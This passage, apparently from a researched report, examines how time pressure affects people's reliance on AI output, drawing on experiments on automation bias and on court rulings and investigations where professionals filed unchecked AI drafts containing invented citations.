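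Lawyers are also responsible for checking what they file, and courts have sanctioned some for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Nobody has as much incentive to check a private letter of advice as an opponent does to check a filing.

Lawyers seem to consider the accuracy risk when choosing a tool. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work* (2026), based on a survey of 848 British legal professionals, reports that they prefer specialist platforms for research and formal drafting and use general chatbots more for internal work. But an internal summary of a client's problem can contain as much confidential information as a court filing.

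An error in a judge's ruling takes effect with the ruling, and the losing side may have to appeal to correct it. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake. The clerk noticed because she had already done the research, which a clerk using AI to save time would not have done.

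Legal research platforms can reduce this problem because they have access to real cases, although Jaitley and colleagues warn that the platforms can still misstate what a court decided. Confidentiality matters less for the many court filings that are already public than for sealed evidence and draft rulings. One side could learn from a leaked draft that it is about to lose while there is still time to settle.

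## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on AI

Experiments that give people the same kind of task with more or less time can separate the effect of time pressure from everything else that goes with a busy job, which surveys of busy people can't do. In most of these experiments, people rely more on an AI's answer when they are short of time. It is less clear whether they also accept more of its mistakes.

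### Automation bias and weight of advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it, can take two forms. A pharmacist might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning, or copy a wrong dose because the software proposed it. To measure how often people adopt wrong suggestions, researchers often ask them for their own answer, show them the AI's answer, and let them answer again. They count it as automation bias if someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. This is a strict test because the person had already found the right answer without help.

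For numerical estimates, researchers commonly calculate the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

**(final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)**

If someone first estimates 40, the AI's answer is 60, and the person settles on 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway to the AI's answer. Someone who stays at 40 scores 0, and someone who adopts the AI's answer scores 1. A person who moves away from the AI's answer, to 35, scores −0.25, and one who overshoots it, to 65, scores 1.25. If the AI's answer is also 40, the weight of advice is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

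Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the AI's answer. In the example this is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), again 0.5. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. Someone who moves from 40 to 45, towards the AI's answer, scores 0.25, and so does someone who moves from 40 to 30, away from it.

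Giving an AI's advice a lot of weight isn't necessarily a bias. If the AI is about as accurate as the person and reached its answer independently, moving halfway towards that answer is sensible. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, so many would do better to rely more on good advice.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The experts first assessed 20 images without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was accurate on about half of the images and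 substantially wrong on many of the rest.

Normalised reliance on the AI averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small difference. If an expert estimated 40 and the AI suggested 60, the difference would move the expert's final answer from about 49.6 to about 50.8. Reliance also fell by about as much, 0.06, with each step up the study's four-step scale of years in the job.

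The AI improved accuracy overall. Without it, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 under the countdown. With it, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. Hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it, although seeing the same images a second time may also have helped a little.

To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even though the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth. The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found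 in other medical specialties.

Time pressure did not make these cases more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in them were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference for statistical significance. With only 19 cases on each side and widely scattered errors, it could easily be due to chance. Some of the 38 cases may not be automation bias, because experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes change a correct estimate to a wrong one without AI advice. The study had no comparison group that repeated the task without the AI.

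In the same team's earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists relied more on an AI's estimates under time pressure. They normally give more weight to an estimate that is close to their own, but this closeness mattered less when they were hurried. They may have been skipping a quick and useful check of whether the AI's answer looked roughly right.

### Mixed results with faces, luggage and hotel reviews

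Other experiments have used simpler tasks and people with no special training. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was 92.3% accurate, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten.

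Part of this increase arose because people's first answers were less accurate after two seconds, so an accurate system disagreed with them more often. The system also helped most when time was shortest. But in every condition, people using the system got fewer than 80% right, so they would have done better by accepting everything it suggested.

Hua and colleagues expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. This difference fits the prediction, but each participant saw only two of the system's errors per condition, too few for a reliable comparison. Results from an earlier version with easier photographs were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

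In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI adviser designed to be wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When the adviser gave fluent explanations written by ChatGPT, the time limit made participants less likely to correct a mistake after good advice and less likely to keep a right answer after bad advice. ChatGPT could write an equally plausible explanation for either verdict. Participants with the time limit used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average, so they rushed more than they had to.

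Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, and cite research by the Berlin psychologists Rieger and Manzey as an example of people relying on automation less when time is short. Rieger and Manzey's results from a visual search task, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), are less clear-cut. People searched less of the image when they were short of time and when they had an automated aid, and they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. Yet people and aid together did worse than the aid alone, so people must have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

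An unreliable aid may not help people who are short of time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags by moving a small window across each image. Some had five seconds per bag and others had ten. The people with five seconds looked at less of the image before deciding that a bag had no weapon, and they detected weapons less well overall. An automated aid that was right 85% of the time lowered performance. Relying on a machine under time pressure helps when the machine is clearly better than the person, but a worker using an unfamiliar chatbot often can't tell whether it is.

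### A queue of customers

A countdown on each image is an odd way to simulate a busy job. In a real laboratory, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider's *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment published in Management Science, came closer to this by varying how fast customers arrived. Participants made recommendations to the customers, some with advice from a good algorithm, some with advice from a worse one, and some with none. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

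People were more willing to follow the algorithm when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. People with the better algorithm gave better recommendations than those working without one, while people with the worse algorithm gave slightly worse recommendations than those without one. This is probably the best experimental evidence that workload, and not just a time limit, makes people rely more on a machine.

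Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the queue was heavy and the algorithm was good, even though everyone would have gained from working faster. In the other conditions, people took the algorithm's advice but still spent time deciding whether to take it. The speedup occurred especially in the later rounds, as participants increasingly accepted the algorithm's suggestion by default.

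Much of the gain in speed therefore came from deliberating less. With a good algorithm this did no harm, and participants who had learned to trust it acted sensibly. But a worker who checks a chatbot's draft as carefully as her own work may finish no earlier. If she turned to the chatbot because she had too much to do, she has a strong reason to read its next draft less carefully, like the overloaded nurse in the earlier example.

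### Ten minutes or thirty

Early studies by Cao, Swaroop and others showed that time pressure affects how people use AI recommendations, but mostly by asking them to choose between fixed answers. Much of the work people give chatbots involves reading documents and writing. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people in the United States a task of this kind.

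Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some of the documents were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Participants had to write an essay explaining their decision. They scored points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how far to trust them, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

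Half of the participants had ten minutes and half had thirty, while people in a pilot without a limit had taken about twenty. Some participants could use a chatbot that had the documents loaded only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, some throughout, and some never. Afterwards, everyone summarised as many of the documents as they could remember, for up to seven points.

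| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given ten minutes and the worst when given thirty (p < 0.001 for the interaction between time and access). However, not all of the individual differences were significant. At ten minutes, early access was significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no chatbot. At thirty minutes, no two of the four essay scores differed significantly. The clearest harm at thirty minutes was to memory. People with the chatbot throughout recalled about two documents, compared with three for people without it.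 They were also worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct, compared with 44%).

The chatbot seems to have narrowed people's thinking even though no more than 15% of any group pasted its text into their essays. Many used it to summarise documents or clarify a point. But with thirty minutes, people who had it throughout looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people working alone. The extra twenty minutes led people without the chatbot to add about two arguments of their own, but led to almost no increase among those who had it from the start.

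An overloaded worker can therefore do better on the task at hand by giving part of it to a chatbot. With ten minutes to write an essay, people scored about 2.75 alone and about 3.5 to 3.8 with the chatbot. They scored 5.76 alone with half an hour, but a worker with three such essays to write in thirty minutes doesn't have that long for each. The chatbot lets her produce three mediocre essays, which an employer may prefer to one good essay and two blank pages. She doesn't give up much understanding either, since people with ten minutes remembered about two documents whether or not they had the chatbot.

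The same figures are a reason not to keep using the chatbot out of habit once the pressure eases, since it seemed to make essays worse and memory poorer when people had more time. More time also helped more than the chatbot did. Twenty more minutes added three points for people working without the chatbot, while the chatbot added about one point for people with ten minutes. Even the best group with ten minutes scored lower than the worst group with more time.

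The experiment did not test one of the main dangers of delegation, that the AI may make things up. The chatbot answered only from the supplied documents, and in testing the researchers never caught it misrepresenting one, so hurried participants lost little by trusting it. A lawyer with ten minutes whose chatbot invents a case could end up far worse off than one who wrote less on her own. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a newer model might help hurried people more.

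### Checking AI's work before a deadline

Of the 2026 experiments, *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to everyday delegation. The researchers hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. They recorded the developers' screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks, then had a language model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved. If a developer took 150 steps and would have needed 250 without AI, the score is (250 − 150) ÷ 250, or 0.4.

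Developers with one hour scored 0.451 on average, and those with four hours scored 0.308 (p = 0.018). The one-hour group used the tools' output more or less unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. They rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8%. The four-hour group more often asked for help with planning, while the one-hour group more often told the tool to carry out the work.

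The study is weaker evidence that deadlines increase delegation than it appears, because Padmakumar and colleagues designed it to test their reliance score, not the effect of deadlines. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance and judged each measure by whether it detected the increase, which their score did. The share of code written by AI was also higher in the hurried group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072). Each combination of task and time limit had only five developers.

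The developers rated their own mental load after the task, and the two groups gave almost identical answers (3.63 and 3.56), even though they had worked differently. A survey asking how stretched they felt would have missed that difference. Researchers who survey workers and rely on self-reported workload to explain AI use could also miss a real link.

Output used unchanged may be correct, so it doesn't always indicate a missed error. To measure missed errors, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible mistakes in a chatbot's answers. They gave 77 people, recruited at two universities, three tasks: ranking items in a survival quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. Participants who let more mistakes through tended to start without reading the task and to paste in whole passages.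 Some of them doubted and questioned the chatbot but still accepted its answer. More careful participants read the task first and edited what they pasted. The time limits were tight enough that people needed the chatbot to finish, but they were the same for everyone, so the study can't show whether a looser deadline would have made people read more carefully.

Interviews with participants in hackathons, short events at which teams build software against the clock, suggest that time pressure might lead people to check AI output less carefully. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), programmers who preferred to take AI code in small pieces that they could review accepted larger pieces under pressure and reviewed them less carefully. They also needed the time for building, debugging and presenting. Some couldn't judge code in areas they didn't understand, a problem that more time would solve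 only if they used it to learn.

Teams under time pressure can still be careful about some decisions. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes teams that produced more AI material than they could read together. One team complained of "No time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions on it". Another decided, about half an hour in, to design its experiment without any AI, because a mistake at that stage would have been impossible to undo. The paper suggests that teams check less when each member has a private AI assistant, but this explanation has not been tested. It proposes an experiment that would vary the time available and whether the assistant is shared.

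AI can also free up time for checking. In a programming study, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people who used a language model got through the early stages faster and had more time left for testing and debugging. Of the 16 who let the model write the code, 11 checked by hand its quality and whether it followed their intended approach. One said they never trusted the model, so they cross-checked its output on different examples.

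The two patterns are compatible if the amount of checking depends on how else people could use the time they save. A programmer in a study has one problem to solve, so minutes saved on writing code can go into testing it. A nurse with six notes to write will probably use the minutes she saves on one to write the next. Checking can also take much longer than writing. For example, confirming one sentence about a patient's medicines may mean calling the pharmacy. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time needed to evaluate an AI's work depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the reader knows and what would happen if the claim were wrong, and can't be inferred from the length of the text.

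### From a supplied tool to a forbidden one

All the participants who used AI in these experiments did so with permission. Most were given a tool on screen, while Padmakumar's developers, who chose their own, were recruited partly because they listed AI tools they regularly used. None faced a disciplinary hearing or handled real patients' confidential information. The experiments therefore provide evidence of how carefully people check AI output under pressure, but very little evidence of whether pressure makes them break a rule to get it.

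Even if time pressure makes people accept an AI's answers more readily, it may not make them more willing to use an unapproved tool. A link is plausible because both behaviors save time. But breaking a rule also involves fear of getting caught and loyalty to colleagues and patients, and there is no reason to expect a ten-second countdown to affect these in the same way it affects checking. A nurse might hurry through drafts from an approved tool every day and still refuse to enter a patient's name into her personal AI account.

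Even the results on checking may not fully apply to people who use banned tools. Experimenters assign the AI to everyone, including people who would never have chosen it. Workers who seek out a banned chatbot probably trust it more than average and might check it less, or they might check it more because an error could reveal that they used it.

The pressure in the laboratory is also mild and brief. It lasts from a few seconds to a few hours, and participants know when it will end. None of them had spent months covering for a vacant post. Tiredness might make people rely on AI far more than a countdown does, and rest might matter more than extra time. Participants lose at most a small bonus for a mistake. Real consequences could make people more careful, although Haduong and Smith's participants did not use advice better overall when a wrong answer cost them money. One study had 28 experts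 and another had 40 developers, so modest effects of this kind would be easy to miss or exaggerate.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice to use an unapproved tool. Participants make forecasts with on-screen advice from a company's AI. In some rounds they can also consult a personal AI, but only by typing a four-character code within ten seconds. The researchers can therefore tell who tries to get the extra advice and who succeeds. However, the code is a small obstacle rather than a ban, and the experiment varies the effort needed to reach the personal AI, not the participants' workload.

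A direct test would combine this with the queue from *Algorithm Reliance*. Participants would have a mediocre approved tool and a better forbidden one, with a modest fine for anyone caught using the forbidden tool. Customers would arrive quickly for half the participants and slowly for the rest. If the participants with the longer queue used the forbidden tool more often, pressure would have caused the difference. If both groups used it equally, the better explanation would be that people prefer the more capable tool.

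## Official investigations and court rulings

Investigators and judges have examined cases in which people gave important work to an AI tool and didn't check the result properly. They traced a single document from the decision to use AI to the harm it caused, which the surveys and experiments could not do. However, they see only the cases that someone noticed, and most of what we learn about motives comes from people who were already in trouble.

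### A child protection report in Victoria

The fullest official account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria. It concerns a worker in the state's child protection service who used ChatGPT in about September 2023 to draft a report for the Children's Court.

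The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed the worker's assessment of the risks to decide what should happen next. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as an example of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided.

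Anyone who read the whole report attentively could have noticed the contradiction. The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text, and the team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed strange language and a weak risk assessment and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The error didn't change any decision about the child, but the parents and the carer said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI.

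The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to present work more professionally, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. The second reason has little to do with workload. The department's writing guide asks for clear and concise reports, but reviewers found overwrought language, American spelling and sentences that made no sense in ChatGPT's text.

The worker denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names first. OVIC didn't believe this, partly because the worker said they had used ChatGPT to save time, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove every identifying detail and then put them all back. Colleagues also said that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use the tool. OVIC could only infer what happened, because an employer's logs show visits to ChatGPT's website but not what people type there. Still,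 its reasoning is convincing, and it applies to both the risk of disclosing personal information and the risk of leaving output unchecked, since people who use a chatbot to save time have a reason to skip removing names and checking facts.

Colleagues had known about the worker's unapproved use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer. None of them admitted using it themselves. The department said the worker had broken several provisions of its general technology policy, but it had no rule on generative AI until it issued guidance in late October 2023. It had covered the risks only in sessions for managers and leaders, who were supposed to discuss them with their teams.

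Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. This figure is fairly uncertain because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. OVIC saw nine examples and agreed that none had affected the assessment of risk as badly as the doll passage. Across the department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had opened ChatGPT's website on work devices in the second half of 2023. When the department's chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, ten replied.

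OVIC ruled on whether the department had taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, and ordered it to block chatbots for child protection staff. It did not examine caseloads, and its report has no information on how many children the worker was responsible for, or on vacancies or overtime in the unit. The reviewers' concerns about how thoroughly the unit assessed risk could reflect overwork or poor supervision. The department could probably have found out more by comparing the unit's caseload with those of other units and checking whether the 100 suspect cases came from the unit's busiest weeks.

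### A government lawyer who lost his draft

The role of pressure is much clearer in an American case, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The judge reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a lawyer with 30 years' experience, 17 of them in the local federal prosecutor's office. Renfer was defending the government in a dispute over which medicines a military health programme covers. His brief included quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited, and it misdescribed several decisions of the region's federal appeals court.

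Renfer testified that he was working on several filings at once and accidentally saved one of them over his draft. He discovered this on 22 December 2025, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. He meant to check the quotations afterwards but didn't, and his assistant filed the brief on his instructions.

If this account is true, pressure led directly to the harm. Renfer had several deadlines, lost the time he had set aside because of an accident, and skipped the checking. The judge also noted that the legal arguments in the filings were valid, so Renfer needed to finish a document rather than rescue a weak case with false quotations.

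There are good reasons to be cautious about Renfer's explanation that he panicked over a lost file, which was his third. He first told the court in writing that the error was "clerical" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. At the hearing, he read a statement that took responsibility but did not mention AI. He admitted using it only when the judge went through the false passages one by one. The lost file is also a more sympathetic explanation than routine carelessness, and only Renfer could confirm it.

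Renfer may also have had a legitimate way to get more time. When the court later ordered him to explain the brief, the head of his division asked for an extension because he was abroad on leave, and the judge granted it. A judge might have refused an extension in December, but Renfer doesn't seem to have asked for one. People under pressure don't always look for the least risky option, which is one reason to doubt that they weigh consequences as neatly as the nurse in the earlier example.

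The judge did not accept the pressure as an excuse. He wrote that invented legal authority is a foreseeable result of using these tools for legal analysis, and that a lawyer who outsources research and writing to them "assumes the risk". He reasoned that excusing people who forgot to check would encourage more people not to check. He limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered serious consequences. Renfer said he had decided to leave his job, but news reports said the Department of Justice had fired him.

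The judge described the tool only as generative AI, so the case is better evidence about unchecked output than about unapproved tools. It did arise in the public sector, though. The local US Attorney responded with instructions rather than extra staff, telling his lawyers to verify every quotation themselves and complete two ethics courses.

Some people may hardly notice that they are delegating work to AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A rushed lawyer who would never use ChatGPT for legal research can still copy an AI answer from the top of a page of search results.

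### What judges make of the excuses

Courts began dealing with this problem in 2023, when two New York lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions in an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings in such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to Charlotin, the lawyers said they had used ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. Like the Swedish physicians, they gave a lack of tools as their reason, rather than a lack of time.

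Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases from the database in which courts sanctioned lawyers. Many of the judges said the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty was to admit to using AI. The rulings below are consistent with this advice. The figures for three of them come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Case | How the lawyers responded | Penalty |
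|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Stood by the fake cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written | $5,000, shared with their firm |
| *Jackson Hospital*, 2025 | Denied using AI, and said a younger attorney had started the motion | Reprimand, and loss of permission to appear in that court |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Was not forthcoming, according to the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use or apologising | $2,500 each, and a six-month suspension from that court |
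| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, 2026 | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them | $110,204 in total |

Judges have given little weight to the reasons behind the errors. In a drug case in Alabama, Judge Terry Moorer fined and reprimanded a defence lawyer, James Johnson, and allowed his client to represent himself. According to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*, Moorer complained that despite what lawyers now know about AI, "the epidemic of citing fake cases continues unabated". He also rejected the idea that having real legal authority for an argument makes up for citing invented cases: "absolutely not; period; end of story; all stop".

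Judges mostly reward honesty rather than reducing penalties for overwork, so lawyers who are caught have less reason to invent a busy week. This makes their claims of overwork somewhat more credible. But lawyers may not know how judges treat these claims when they first respond, and they may still want a sympathetic excuse for clients, employers and licensing bodies.

Some explanations are also wrong. In *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic* (2025), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the judge asked Cassie Preston whether she had used generative AI at any point in preparing a motion. She replied, "No, sir", and said that a younger attorney had started the motion and that she had finished it without checking the citations as carefully as she should have. The judge reprimanded her, and her firm, Gordon Rees, accepted responsibility for her conduct. Even by her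 account, a senior person relied on a draft that somebody else had produced, as in the child protection case.

### Two severe penalties

The lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a dispute over a city fireworks show in Tennessee, offered no excuse for the errors in their briefs. Bush (2026) wrote for a panel of three federal appeal judges that the briefs of Van Irion and Russ Egli contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. The judges ordered the two men to supply copies of the cases they had cited and to explain whether they had used AI and how they had checked the briefs. The lawyers replied that the order was void, in part because the court's clerk rather than a judge had signed it.

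Bush explained that the judges set the fines at $15,000 each because the misconduct spanned three appeals and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate" to stop such cases. The judges also considered that a Tennessee court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour and that a federal court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it.

The judges never established whether either lawyer had used AI, so the case provides a lot of evidence about penalties but almost none about workload. Bush raised a different possible cause of fake citations, quoting an earlier ruling that AI tools are more likely to invent cases when little or no real authority supports the point. Some fake citations may therefore come from lawyers who had plenty of time but a bad argument. Bush left open whether this was true of Whiting's appeal.

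In *Couvrette*, a woman sued her two brothers for $12 million and control of the family's Oregon winery. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 invented cases and eight false quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog. The judge regarded removing the fake cases while leaving the claims in place as a cover-up rather than a correction. According to the ABA Journal, he also thought that if any misuse of AI justified ending a party's case, this one did. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was not licensed in Oregon, so a local lawyer, Tim Murphy, also served in a procedural role.

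A lawyer can be overloaded for five months, but errors in three briefs over that period look more like a habit than a response to one bad week. The case also shows that a second lawyer provides little protection if his role is mostly a formality.

The total of $110,204 is the largest penalty among the American cases in Charlotin's database, according to Vaquill, ahead of $85,568 in fees in a Florida case. Awards this large mostly reflect the time opponents spend exposing the errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents have learned to ask to be paid for this work, and that one Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500. Gordon Rees paid or offered its opponents the full $55,721 they asked for.

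The fees show that an unchecked draft can increase the total workload. A lawyer may save a few hours by not checking, while the opposing lawyers and the judge spend many more. In *Whiting*, the judges had to verify every citation themselves. Similar extra work arises outside the courts, but nobody is billed for it. After one worker took a shortcut that probably saved an afternoon, the Victorian department had to investigate, write a new report, notify the family and review 796 cases.

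### Checking failures with approved AI

Some lawyers have filed false citations from AI tools that their own employers supplied. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 Wyoming case about a fire that the plaintiffs blamed on a hoverboard, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a large American injury firm, asked the firm's in-house AI platform to add case law to a draft. Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two other lawyers $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing and they hadn't checked it.

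The platform produced fake cases even though the firm had approved it. The lawyer may have trusted it more because it came from his employer, but one filing isn't enough to tell whether this happens often.

Lawyers can also misunderstand what an approved tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm who admitted that invented authorities had appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI mistakenly believed that the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

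Connecting an AI tool to a real legal database helps, but it doesn't prevent all errors. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found made-up or false material in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers. Newer versions may do better. But in *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeal judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

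Several people can also miss the same error. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, three lawyers defending a former prisons commissioner confirmed that ChatGPT had invented citations in two of their motions. Each lawyer may have assumed that another had checked the citations.

### Errors from judges' chambers

Two federal judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 they withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and in October they explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee overseeing the courts.

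Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke his chambers' policy and the law school's. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order from public documents in the case.

Both judges said that staff had released a draft too early. Neals blamed human error, and Wingate a lapse in human oversight. They explained how the drafts got out, but not why the intern and the clerk used AI. An intern might be overloaded, afraid of looking slow, or used to writing with ChatGPT at college. Judges also have reputations to protect, and blaming a missed review step is easier than admitting that the chambers had too much work or that nobody was supervising the intern closely.

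The cases show that fear of punishment is not enough to prevent false citations, even among people who work for a judge and know the consequences better than most. The two errors came to light because the parties' lawyers read the rulings and complained.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A barrister's list of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 100 in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

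Most of these cases have nothing to do with workplaces. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that courts worldwide have mainly caught people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in October 2026, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

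The number of new cases overall seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He had counted 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. At that rate, the full quarter would have about 200. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds many cases late. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, but by late November it held 2,217 from before October, so he must have added at least 33 older cases in those six weeks. He will presumably find more. He also told Bloomberg that maintaining the database was "starting to feel a bit too much", so he may be searching less thoroughly.

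The errors are also becoming harder to spot. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) said the problem was growing and showed no sign of easing. The court noted that it now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law, as *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) explains. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but finding out that a real case doesn't support a claim requires reading it, which a busy opponent or judge may not do. A drop in fake cases therefore doesn't show that lawyers have started checking more. If AI drafts improve, a lawyer who files them unread will get caught less often and may conclude that checking was never necessary.

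The database can't give an error rate either, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and AI-assisted filings that were fine. Charlotin includes a case when a court has found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, and sometimes when AI use was only alleged. America has more than a million lawyers, and most legal professionals in the 8am survey used general-purpose AI tools for work, so 587 cases would be very few compared with the number of lawyers using these tools. In 2025 Charlotin suspected that there were many more cases than he had found, and by late 2026 he told Robert that there weren't that many, all things considered, though both statements could be true.

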